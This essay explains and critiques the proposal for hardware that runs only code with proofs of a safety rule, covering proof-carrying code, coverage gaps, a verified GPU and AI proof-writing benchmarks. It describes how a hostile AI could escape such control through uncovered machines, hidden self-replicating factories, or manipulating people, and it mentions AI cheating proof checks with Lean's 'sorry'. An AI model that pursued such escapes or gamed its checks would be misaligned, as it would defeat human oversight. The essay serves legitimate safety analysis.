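# Replacing the world's unverified computers with proof-checking hardware

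## What is proof-checking hardware, and what is it supposed to guarantee?

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed kind of computing device that would refuse to run any program without a valid mathematical proof that it obeys a stated safety rule. The idea comes from *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), a manifesto by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research, who call it "provably compliant hardware". They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and the superintelligence that may follow it within a few years. Most safety research tries to train good behaviour into the AI. In *Provably Safe AGI*, a talk he gave in May 2023, Omohundro had already called such methods important but too "soft" for the "hard" guarantees he wanted. The manifesto proposes building the guarantee into the machines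 that run AI, so that it would hold regardless of the AI's intelligence or goals.

Most of the proposal's techniques come from formal verification, a branch of computer science that is decades older than the current worry about AI. The proposal is easier to follow if we start there.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is a precise, formal statement of what a program or device must or must not do. "This program never writes to memory outside the sixteen bytes that start at address s" is a specification, because any given write either breaks the rule or doesn't. "This program is safe" is too vague to be one. A formal proof that a program meets its specification is a list of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from earlier steps or from agreed axioms. A proof checker is a small program that tests every step mechanically. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the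 proof or whether a human could follow it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's example is Metamath, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. According to the Metamath project's guide, each step of a proof applies an axiom or something already proved, whereas many proof systems allow a command that amounts to "fill in the obvious part here". The checker can therefore be very short. The one that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Metamath's main library now holds over 40,000 proofs built from the axioms of set theory. A bug in a checker could still let a false proof through. For that reason, the project runs several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, on the same library, according to the notes to *mmverify.py*, a Python checker that Raph Levien originally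 wrote.

Finding a proof is far harder than checking one, which takes a single pass. A proof is a string of symbols, and even with only two symbols there are 2ⁿ candidate strings of length n, so each extra symbol doubles the search. Splitting the problem into smaller proofs greatly reduces the search. Searching separately for two proofs of length n means 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates, while searching for one proof of twice the length means 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates against about a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to get good at splitting problems this way, much as human programmers reason about one small function at a time.

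The gap shows up in measurements too, though unevenly. Isenberg and Wehrheim (2014), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3*, had a program find proofs about circuit designs and then timed the check. For a 128-bit multiplier the search took 73,910 seconds, more than twenty hours, and the check took 0.17 seconds. For one circuit from a verification competition the figures were 2.92 seconds and 1.11. (Their title invites confusion: in the chip-design literature "proof-carrying hardware" means a circuit design that arrives with a proof about itself, not a chip that demands proofs of the software it runs.)

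The proposal would not work without this asymmetry. People would have to understand only the specification and a few hundred lines of checker code, and would not be expected to read a superintelligent system's program or the proof that comes with it.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee, both then at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same asymmetry to develop a way of running strangers' programs. Their first paper on it, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), deals with the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls the whole machine. The kernel can work faster if users may install small pieces of their own code inside it, but one bad piece can corrupt everything. The kernel can interpret such code slowly, checking each operation, or it can accept only code with a trusted person's cryptographic signature. In *Proof-Carrying Code*,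 Necula calls the signature scheme weak, since trusted people also make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. He wanted evidence about what the code does, whereas a signature shows only where it came from.

The code consumer, whoever is responsible for the machine that will run the program, first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains the specification, the rules of proof, and the conditions the consumer guarantees will hold when the program starts. The producer compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and ships the proof with the code. The consumer's machine then derives from the code a logical statement that must be true for the code to be safe, and checks whether the attached proof proves that statement. The program can run only if the check passes, after which it can run any number of times without further checking.

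Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, small programs that look at each incoming piece of network traffic and decide whether an application wants it. Their policy allows a filter to read the packet, and to read and write a scratch area of sixteen bytes. It may touch no other memory. Write wr(a) for "address a is safe to write to", and let s be the address where the scratch area starts. The kernel promises that

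wr(s + j) holds for every j that is a multiple of 8, with 0 ≤ j < 16.

The multiples of 8 are there because the processor writes eight bytes at a time. Suppose a filter contains an instruction that writes to s + 8. The machine derives the requirement wr(s + 8), and the proof is a single line that substitutes j = 8 into the promise. If the programmer had written s + 16, by accident or otherwise, the requirement would be wr(s + 16). The promise only covers offsets below 16, so no valid proof exists for the producer to attach. Real filters produce longer statements because they branch and calculate some addresses as they run, but those statements consist of requirements like this one.

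Tampering can't get a program that violates the policy past the check. If an attacker changes the code, the machine will nearly always derive a different statement from it, which the old proof doesn't prove. Changing the proof normally makes it invalid. If someone alters both and the check still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Checking a proof was much faster than producing one, as one would hope. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and took 1 to 3 milliseconds for each of four filters, whereas their theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it did not get stuck and need help. With no checks to perform during execution, the filters ran about ten times faster than standard interpreted ones. But they were only 8 to 47 instructions long and had no loops. Necula doubted that proving finished programs safe in this way would scale to software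 of realistic size, and had more hope for compilers that generate the proof as they translate the code. The proof also shows only that a filter follows the policy's rules about memory, so a filter that passes can still pick out the wrong packets.

### The 2023 proposal

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. During training, a model learns from very large amounts of data. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a US congressional commission, describes training as often the most computing-intensive part of building a model. Training produces the model weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Running the trained model on new inputs is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable machine can run the model without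 training it again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model open-weight if its weights are publicly available.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose three steps. First, AI discovers algorithms and knowledge, much as it does now. Second, AI rewrites what it has found as proof-carrying code. Third, industry adopts a global standard for hardware and operating systems that run only such code, with specifications as strict as the risk requires.

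Tegmark and Omohundro say the powerful systems they want people to deploy would generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy inside to verify. Their more radical proposal is to have a network do the learning, then have either it or a second AI that studies its weights turn what it learned into conventional code. In a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark showed this for a task far simpler than holding a conversation. His group trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automatic tool to extract the learned method as Python code, and proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any two numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. In a November 2025 talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported on AI systems that write both the program and the proof once a person has supplied the specification. They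 succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These results are encouraging for writing proven software, but they don't show whether a processor restricted to proven code could run anything like today's AI.

The central hardware concept is the provable contract, which is secure hardware that controls an action and checks a formal rule before allowing it. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that won't fly into buildings, and a GPU that won't run code without a proof. A chip might also accept a program only until an expiry date or only inside a permitted area, or it might stop working unless a regulator keeps sending it short-lived digital tokens, which would let the regulator shut it down. "Meta-contracts" would govern changes to the contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure.

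They argue that such rules would constrain software like laws of physics. A program could no more get a proof-checking GPU to run it without a proof than it could turn its computer into a perpetual motion machine. Courts enforce ordinary contracts by punishing a breach afterwards, whereas this hardware would make the breach impossible. Tegmark stresses that by "provable" he means that a violation is physically impossible, not that the proof would convince a judge. The manifesto's central claim is therefore that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what is provably impossible."

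The subtitle goes further and calls this the only path to controllable AGI. The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. This looks right for a finite machine with a complete formal description, since one could in principle check every state. It is less helpful as practical guidance, because a program can be safe even if its shortest safety proof is too long for anyone to find or store, and proof-checking hardware would reject that program along with the dangerous ones. Tegmark and Omohundro accept "a fair amount of inconvenience" as a consequence.

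To illustrate a world of such devices, they take a bioterrorism scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey by the Center for AI Safety. A terrorist group wants to release a deadly virus over a densely populated area. It uses an AGI to design the virus and plan its manufacture, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and assemble the particles, disperses them with AGI-controlled drones, and then has AGI accounts spread its message on social media. Proof-checking devices, if they were everywhere, would block the group at every stage. The design software would not produce a molecule without a proof that it is safe for humans. The GPUs in the data centre would not run an uncertified AI program, and chip factories would not sell GPUs that lack the safety checks. The DNA synthesiser would not start and the drones would not take off without a proof of safety, and the bots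 could not flood social media because they would have no proof of being human.

An attraction of these devices is that none of them has to recognise a terrorist, but some of their specifications are much harder to write than others. It is easy to state the rule that a GPU must reject programs without valid proofs, whereas a rule that a molecule must be safe for humans would need a formal account of much of human biology, and a proof would protect people only as far as that account was right. Tegmark and Omohundro respond to the general worry about specifications by proposing to begin with what people can already specify, such as a rule that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. Proofs about a chip have a similar limitation, because they are about a mathematical description that may not match the physical chip. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and a workable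 theory of provably compliant hardware among the unsolved problems.

They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those. Their model for the rules is drug regulation, where a company has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it may sell a medicine. Society would similarly agree on safety standards for AI, but the chips would enforce them, and the law would require every provider of "sufficiently powerful hardware" to sell only chips that check for compliance.

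The obligation has to reach that far because some people would rather not comply. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that malicious users could not use even an openly published AGI to cause harm that breaks the rules built into "the hardware it must run on". At present, nothing would force it to run on such hardware. They acknowledge that people with bad intentions can run open models on whatever machines they can get. Practically all of those are legacy machines, meaning computers of any age that run programs without requiring a proof. A GPU made next year without a proof checker will be a legacy machine too. On such a computer, an attached proof is extra data, and a program without one runs equally well. Whether one legacy machine left in service could defeat the guarantee depends on what it can do, alone or with others.

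## Does the guarantee fail if even one dangerous computer is left out?

Written out in full, Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee is a conditional. Call a machine dangerous if it can train or run an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, whether alone or linked to others. Let S be the specification that every program has to meet, and H the harm that people want to prevent. Then:

If every dangerous machine runs only code proven to meet S, and S rules out H, then no AI causes H.

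An AI that causes H has to run on some machine, and that machine is dangerous by definition. If every dangerous machine runs only code that meets S, and no code that meets S causes H, then such an AI has nowhere to run. The proposal is appealing because this holds however intelligent the AI is.

Suppose one dangerous machine remains uncovered. The conditional still holds, but one of its premises is now false, so nobody can use it to conclude that H won't happen. An AI on the uncovered machine may violate S, and proofs about other computers don't constrain what it does. H may still never happen, since the machine might only be used to render films, but people would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that they could otherwise have ruled out.

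The answer depends on which computers count as dangerous. A laptop that can neither run a dangerous system nor contribute much to one doesn't need to be replaced. But ten thousand modest machines might be dangerous together even if none is dangerous alone, so whoever decides which machines to replace has to consider combinations of them.

Full coverage would not be enough. The specification S must also rule out H, and the checker must be sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this point in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, about a version of the idea that has a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves an AI safe according to both. He argues that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather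 people spent the time asking directly which threats worry them and why.

A proof also depends on its axioms being true, as Omohundro acknowledges in online comments defending the proposal. His example is the one-way function, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions, but nobody has proved that they exist, so cryptographers assume it as an axiom and prove their systems secure from there. If the assumption is false, many systems with valid security proofs may be insecure. Omohundro would also take some assumptions about physics as axioms. He calls this risky against an AI that might control matter well enough to violate them, although he thinks that unlikely.

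The people who run the covered machines can correct a bad specification or a faulty checker themselves, given time and skill, but coverage also depends on people who may not want to take part.

### What the completeness argument shows

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue against other approaches to AI safety, but their argument also applies to computers without proof-checking hardware. If a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may well find that way.

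The first step works for a very small machine, such as an electronic lock with four internal states, numbered 0 to 3. The lock starts in state 0, adds 2 at every tick, wraps round at 4, and opens the door if it ever reaches 3. It goes from 0 to 2, then back to 0, and repeats forever. Writing out those two moves proves that the door never opens.

In principle, one can describe any fixed, finite machine so completely that only that machine fits the description, apart from the names of its states. If no proof of safety follows from the description, then by the completeness theorem some machine fits the description and violates the safety property. Only one machine fits, so that machine is unsafe, as Tegmark and Omohundro claim.

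But suppose the description leaves out the lock's starting state. A lock that starts in state 1 also fits this shorter description, and at the next tick it reaches 3 and opens. Safety can't be proved from the shorter description, even though the real lock is as safe as before. Descriptions of physical computers have similar gaps, because engineers usually describe them in terms of ones and zeros and leave out heat, wear and stray electric fields. When a proof is missing, we know only that the description permits a violation, and the machine itself may or may not have one.

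Even when a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find. A machine with just 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives chess as an example of a problem that is decidable but infeasible to compute. The game has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so a finite search would find the correct evaluation of each one, but no computer could finish it. He argues that checking even one fixed system is, in the worst case, as hard as problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

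The argument also weakens if the safety property has to hold for finite systems of every possible size. Suppose each machine in a network forwards its messages to exactly one machine, and no two forward to the same one. If the network is finite, every machine receives messages. But in an infinite row, where machine 1 forwards to machine 2, machine 2 to machine 3 and so on, nothing reaches machine 1. The completeness theorem covers infinite models too, so the infinite row rules out a proof from that description alone, even though nobody could build it and no finite network would violate the property.

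Two changes partly solve this problem. If the network has at most a thousand machines, a proof exists once that limit is added to the description. A stronger theory, such as the set theory behind Metamath, can define "finite" and prove this particular fact for every finite size. But no fixed set of sound rules can prove every fact of this sort. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, on which Gumbau Mezquita relies. An algorithm that could list every statement true in all finite structures could be used to decide whether any given program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do.

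Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion from results like these. He argues that nobody can ever verify a general, self-modifying AI as safe in a lasting way. He relies partly on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, answers an earlier argument of this kind. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out predicting what a particular one will do. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable, and engineers regularly write far more sophisticated ones whose behaviour they can reason about.

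Omohundro gives an example of designing a program to make proof easier. It may be impossible to predict how long a program will take to solve a hard logical puzzle, but if the programmer adds a time limit and a safe fallback, it's easy to prove that the program stops by the limit. A proof-checking chip wouldn't need to sort all programs into safe and unsafe, because it would reject any without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita himself counts proof-carrying code among the strategies that gain safety by giving up something else, such as generality.

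His argument about self-modification is stronger. A certificate for the current version of a program doesn't cover modified versions that the program makes of itself. On a covered machine, each new version would need its own proof, but on an uncovered one, an AI could rewrite itself any number of times without being checked.

The second step of the completeness argument, from the existence of a violation to its discovery, depends on the difficulty of the search rather than on logic. If a computer opens only to someone who enters a secret 256-bit key, an intruder can get in by guessing the key. But there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷, and people who use such keys rely on nobody guessing right. A search can be too large for an attacker looking for a violation, just as it can be for a defender looking for a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is more persuasive as advice to be cautious.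 Nobody knows how capable a future adversary would be, so it's unwise to depend on its failure to find a flaw.

This uncertainty largely disappears with an uncovered machine. The world's dangerous computers, considered as one system, can run a program that violates S if even one of them is a legacy machine, because someone can load the program there. An attacker would still need the program and access to the machine, but wouldn't need to find a flaw, since the machine normally runs unproven code. It isn't safe to assume that no one would try. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that someone leaked the weights of a Meta language model within a week of the company giving researchers access, and that an anonymous hacker set up a chatbot with the goal of destroying humanity.

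They also repeat a well-known lock-picker's maxim that "security is only as good as its weakest link". They mean the physical security of devices, but the maxim applies equally well to a whole population of devices. If a missing proof is reason enough to distrust a single AI system, it is also reason enough to distrust a world in which only 99.9% of dangerous machines require proofs.

### Could people guard the devices and leave the computers alone?

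Tegmark and Omohundro write that AGI computations are only dangerous when they lead to harmful actions. This suggests that people could get around the problem of legacy machines by covering the things an AI might misuse, such as DNA synthesisers, weapons and power grids, instead of the computers that run AI. The guarantee would then be that if every device through which an AI could cause H blocks its own use for H, no AI causes H, whatever computer it runs on.

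For some devices the rule would be simple. A DNA synthesiser could accept only sequences cryptographically signed by a public body responsible for approving them, so it wouldn't have to work out whether a sequence is dangerous. If a missile's controls require a set of valid authorisations and the hardware is sound, no AI can launch the missile through those controls without them. When a narrow harm depends on a particular device, guarding that device can work without any control over the world's computers.

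Covering every dangerous device is difficult because there are so many. Omohundro lists ten ways criminals or AIs could profit from taking over self-driving cars alone, including killing a passenger for hire, spreading pathogens, demanding ransom from a car's owner, and causing many crashes at once to overwhelm the emergency services. Every other kind of device that could do comparable damage would also have to be covered, including some that nobody has yet thought of as dangerous. Omohundro accepts the scale of this, and says that he and Tegmark want to upgrade "humanity's entire infrastructure". Old devices are also a problem, because a synthesiser that makes any sequence its owner types in would remain uncovered, as would an old GPU.

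People are even harder to secure than devices. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, which is one reason they don't want small groups to control nuclear weapons. Their remedy is hardware that acts only under precisely specified conditions. That may work for a missile, but an AI could also persuade someone to do damage with ordinary tools, and proof-checking hardware can't control what that person does. Securing devices therefore can't support the claim that no AI will cause a catastrophe, though it may support narrower claims about particular weapons or laboratories.

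If the computers are covered but nothing else is guarded, a program on a covered machine could still cause damage through flaws in other systems. Suppose it sends a series of ordinary requests to an old database server, and they happen to trigger a bug that nobody knows about. Proving beforehand that the program couldn't cause this damage would require a description of every system it might contact, including unknown bugs. Without that description, S would have to forbid almost all contact with the outside world, making the program nearly useless. Repairing the database removes the problem. So the claim that S rules out H depends partly on how robust everything else is, and guarding devices makes it easier to write an adequate S.

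Omohundro concludes that people need both accountability for where AIs come from and infrastructure that can withstand malicious AIs. Laws deter people through fines and prison, but if someone can release harmful AI agents anonymously, there may be nobody to punish. This is a good reason to do both, but it doesn't reduce the number of machines the guarantee has to cover.

### An AI that builds its own infrastructure

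In a 2024 online discussion of an essay critical of formal verification, a commenter argued to Omohundro that protecting our infrastructure would be at best a partial solution, because an AGI could act outside it. In the commenter's scenario, someone who controlled an AGI and wanted to take over could set up hidden underground or away from Earth. Self-replicating factories could then produce whatever the takeover required, once robots were good enough to start the process.

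Omohundro replied that the problem was "potentially huge". He said he had designs for an end state that would guarantee peace and abundance, but that they required all AIs to operate under "a single proven infrastructure". He thought the transition to that state carried the highest risk. He also expected an adversarial AI to do everything it could to hide and gather resources.

The scenario is speculative, since no one has a factory that can copy itself, let alone one that can make advanced chips underground. But it helps show what each kind of protection can do. If people guard only devices, the objection succeeds, because the hidden AI would make its own. If proof-checking hardware covered every dangerous computer, the AI would have no uncovered machine to run on, so it could not start building more. A single uncovered computer could therefore matter far more than its computing power suggests,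 because it could be used to make others.

"Every dangerous machine" therefore has to include machines that don't exist yet. Coverage stops being complete when someone switches on a new chip without a checker. This may be why Tegmark and Omohundro want early protection for chip factories and their supply chains as well as for the GPUs.

Omohundro suggested defending against hidden AIs with a network of sensors. Each sensor would come with a proof that it transmits nothing unless it detects an agreed sign of danger, so rival states might accept one another's sensors on their territory. He thought this could make possible treaties that would prevent "hidden rogue AIs" in the desert, but added that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well. The idea is attractive because it would make inspection less intrusive, but a sensor can only detect what happens near it, so the network would still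 miss an AI underground or in space if no one had put a sensor there.

His remark about the intermediate period is perhaps the most important part of the exchange. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said he expected the necessary changes to come only after large-scale AI-powered attacks had begun. He has also written in his comments that people may need to adopt coarse protective measures quickly, before they can build the infrastructure they ultimately want. By his account, then, the guarantee would be available only at the end of the process, after the most dangerous years, so any protection during those years would have to work without it.

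### Three claims that share the word "guarantee"

Some of the disagreement about the proposal comes from confusing claims of very different strength. The most modest is a guarantee to the owner of a covered machine that it will not run code that violates S, whatever anyone else does. Tegmark and Omohundro make this claim when they tell anyone who wants to be sure that "their AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" to run only versions that provably obey those requirements. They also make it when they say that malicious users couldn't coax a company's model into doing what it provably cannot do, as long as the model stays on the company's machines. This guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't protect the owner from other people's computers. A laboratory could be certain that its own AI will never design a virus, and its staff could still catch one designed by someone else's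 AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about openly published AGI holds if coverage is complete, since it assumes that only covered hardware is available to run the AGI. In their summary, they state this assumption more explicitly by describing a future in which all the AGI that anyone ever deploys consists of proof-carrying code.

The strongest claim is an unconditional guarantee that AI will not cause H anywhere in the world. Many readers will take "a guaranteed solution to the control problem" to mean this. To derive it from the conditional guarantee, someone must first show that every dangerous machine is covered, that the specification is correct and that the checker is sound. The manifesto gives reasons for wanting these conditions met and calls for global standards to meet them, but it doesn't show that they are met or soon will be.

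A small calculation shows how far apart the claims are. Suppose 1,000 dangerous sites remain uncovered, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of hosting a disaster over some period. These numbers are only illustrative. Each site has a 99.9% chance of getting through the period without one, so the chance that all of them do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one disaster is

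1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The risk falls to about 1% with 10 uncovered sites and to 0.1% with one. It reaches zero, giving the world a guarantee, only when every site is covered. The owner of a covered site has the same guarantee in all these cases. Reducing the number of uncovered sites from 1,000 to 10 would still be very valuable, even without a guarantee for the world, because it would lower the risk.

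The assumption of independence could mislead in either direction. If all 1,000 sites ran copies of the same model, and that model was either harmless everywhere or disastrous everywhere, the total chance of a disaster could be as low as 0.1%. But a determined group would need only one site to run a dangerous program. Closing 990 sites might send the group to one of the remaining ten, raising the chance of a disaster at each of those. The adversary that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind would act more like this group than at random.

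The calculation also assumes that covered machines never fail, which Omohundro doesn't claim. He says that in general people can't prevent physical failures, but can accurately bound their probability and design systems that limit the damage. If a million covered machines each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a way that let a disaster through, the total chance would be about 0.1%, the same as for one uncovered site in the example. So even complete coverage would leave a small chance of disaster, not the impossibility described in the manifesto. The size of that chance would depend on how well engineers could build the chips.

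## Can a processor that runs only proven code be built, and could it run today's AI?

No AI accelerator on sale today requires a proof before it runs a program. But most of the parts for such a chip exist separately, and in 2026 a student at MIT finished a proof that a small GPU design behaves as its instruction set specifies. It is less clear what the finished chip could run, because today's AI systems are neural networks, and nobody knows how to prove what people most want to know about them.

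### From loading to refusal

Tegmark and Omohundro don't give a circuit design for their hardware, but they describe its parts in several places, and we can work out roughly how those parts would fit together.

The chip first needs a proof checker. AI may write the programs and the proofs, but people have to write the checker. The chip also needs protected storage for the specification and for the cryptographic keys used to check who may change it. Apple's products already have something similar called the Secure Enclave, a walled-off part of the chip that stores keys where ordinary software can't read them.

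The start-up process also needs protection. The first program a computer runs when switched on controls what loads next, so an attacker who replaced it could skip the checker. The usual defence is to fix that program permanently in the chip and have it verify each later piece before handing over control. Tegmark and Omohundro want the operating system itself to consist of proof-carrying code.

Finally, the chip has to respond to tampering. The proposed design includes sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, with a precise rule for when the chip should warn other devices and when it should erase its keys. Fuses could disable it permanently. The proposal acknowledges that anyone could disable the machine by deliberately setting off the sensors.

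Suppose a user wants to add two lists of numbers, A and B, and store the sums in a third list, C. The chip's specification allows a program to write only to memory that belongs to the user's job. The chip first copies the program and its proof to a place where no other software can alter them, so that nobody can swap the program between the check and the run. It then derives the statement that the proof must establish, as with Necula and Lee's packet filters. In this case, the statement is that every address in C that the program writes to lies inside the job's memory, for every length of list the program accepts. The chip runs the program if the proof is valid and establishes this statement. Otherwise, it refuses to run the program and returns an error.

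After a successful check, the chip can store a short fingerprint of the program and next time only compare fingerprints. This is Tegmark and Omohundro's answer to the worry that checking would slow computers down, and it works well for a program that runs repeatedly without changing. It helps less with software that generates new code as it runs. Machine-learning compilers often do this, for example by producing a new version of a program for each new input size. Either each version would need its own proof, or one proof would have to cover them all.

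The stored fingerprints would also have to record which specification the program passed. If a regulator tightened the specification, old proofs might not show that programs met the new one, and any program without a new proof would stop working that day. The regulator would probably have to announce changes well in advance, which is awkward if a change responds to a newly discovered danger.

### Proofs about real machines

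Tegmark and Omohundro's example of large-scale verification is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers completed the main correctness proof in 2009. Tegmark and Omohundro say it took "gargantuan effort", and they don't expect people to verify the world's infrastructure by hand this way.

Researchers have proved processors correct too. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes several earlier projects. CakeML's developers verified a processor to go with their verified compiler, and other groups have linked the meaning of a program's source code to the signals a simple machine exchanges with the outside world. Another group built hardware enclaves with proofs about their security. These projects mostly concern central processors (CPUs), whereas most large AI systems run on GPUs.

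Lee's design, Mangrove, is a GPU, and Lee believes it is the first parallel processor with an explicit scheduler to have such a proof. A GPU runs threads in groups called warps, in which every thread carries out the same instruction on different data. To save time, Mangrove starts some instructions before earlier ones have finished and completes some out of order. The instruction set describes a much simpler machine that finishes each instruction before beginning the next. Lee proved that the simpler machine could also have done anything the attached computer can observe Mangrove doing. The proof covers every version in which the number of warps and the number of threads per warp are both powers of two greater than one.

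As an exception, the specification allows the machine to do anything if a program breaks certain rules, for instance by writing to a shared control register while several warps are active. A program's author therefore has to prove that the program never breaks these rules.

The main theorem connects proofs about GPU programs, called kernels, to the hardware's output. The notation {P} k {Q} means that if condition P holds in memory before kernel k starts, then k finishes and Q holds afterwards. Suppose someone has proved {P₁} k₁ {Q₁}, {P₂} k₂ {Q₂} and so on for a series of kernels. If the attached computer follows the loading procedure and makes each Pᵢ true before kᵢ starts, the data it downloads after kᵢ will satisfy Qᵢ.

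Lee did this for one kernel, a 22-instruction program that computes C[i] = A[i] + B[i] for every position i in the lists. The proof shows that it always finishes, never triggers undefined behaviour, and leaves the correct sums in memory. It assumes, among other things, that C doesn't overlap A or B. So for one small program, proofs now cover every step from the instructions down to a description of the circuit. But Mangrove has no proof checker, so it would also run an unproven kernel, and the theorem wouldn't cover the result.

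The theorem also leaves out much of a commercial GPU. Mangrove has a single core and no data cache, while accelerators in data centres have around a hundred cores or more. Lee treats the arithmetic units as interchangeable parts and doesn't verify them, so the hardware proof would still hold if a multiplier were faulty. The proof doesn't fully cover the machine Lee tested, either. Lee wrote the design in a hardware language called Bluespec, then translated it by hand into the language of the proof assistant. A verified compiler can turn the translated version into a circuit description, but the circuit in the tests came from the ordinary Bluespec compiler, which nobody has verified. Lee also changed about ten lines of the scheduler to run standard benchmark programs.

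Those tests used an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to act as different circuits. Mangrove ran at 125 MHz, about half the clock speed of Vortex, an open-source GPU that Lee used for comparison. On a benchmark that was mostly arithmetic, Mangrove completed 2.89 instructions per clock cycle against Vortex's 1.43, which roughly made up for the slower clock. It did worse on matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. With eight warps, Mangrove needed 293,025 cycles and Vortex needed 125,037, so at half the clock speed Mangrove would take about 4.7 times as long. With sixteen warps, the ratio falls to about 2.3. Lee attributes the extra cycles to the missing cache and expects engineers could add one without redoing the proof of the core. That seems plausible, but neither machine resembles a commercial accelerator, so the comparison can't show how much verification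 would reduce performance at that scale.

A proof about a circuit description also can't rule out faults or sabotage in the factory, or an attack on the finished chip with a laser or an unusual voltage. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor that charges a little each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. A chip manufactured from a verified design could still contain this capacitor. Tegmark and Omohundro propose protected factories and chips designed to make such flaws easy for inspectors to detect, but both are still research problems.

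The way Lee produced the proofs supports the proposal more directly. Lee wrote the specifications by hand and used AI to generate many of the proof scripts. The proof assistant checks every step, so a reader doesn't need to trust the AI and has to audit only the statement of the theorem and the assumptions behind it. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same division of labour for everything that runs on the hardware they propose.

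### How well does AI write proven programs?

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having AI write both a program and its proof. It reports the success rates that Tegmark, a co-author, quoted in 2025: 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In one task, the AI has to add two numbers given as lists of bits. The specification requires the output to be a valid list of bits whose value equals the sum of the two inputs.

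The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed quality checks and were used in the experiments. They come from earlier verification benchmarks, programming puzzles and the documentation of mathematical libraries. The researchers used off-the-shelf language models. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and received the error messages from its failed attempts. Software also scanned the answers for cheating, such as the use of the Lean command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without a proof.

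AI's scores in Dafny and Lean, which differ by a factor of three, are not directly comparable. About 63% of the usable Lean tasks came from a single collection that had no counterpart in the other languages. The languages also divide the work differently. Dafny passes the logical work to an automated solver, a large program whose verdict the user trusts. In Lean, the AI has to construct an explicit proof that a much smaller program can check. A chip with a few hundred lines of checker code needs an explicit proof, so the lower Lean score may be more relevant. Komendantskaya (2025) explains in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that solvers can narrow the gap between the two approaches by writing out evidence for a simpler program to check.

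Other benchmarks have produced lower success rates. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of them in Dafny. *VERINA* (Ye, 2026), which supplied some of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks, reports that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but found a valid proof for only 4.9%, with one try at each. Newer models would probably do better on both. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate on an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

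A high success rate can also mean very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method on 164 short Python problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal claim about their output, so Dafny had checked such things as whether they terminate and not whether they give the right answer. Only 1.9% tied their proof to a separately defined specification. (Some of the others could still have stated a meaningful goal in another form, and the earlier method was never meant to prove full correctness.)

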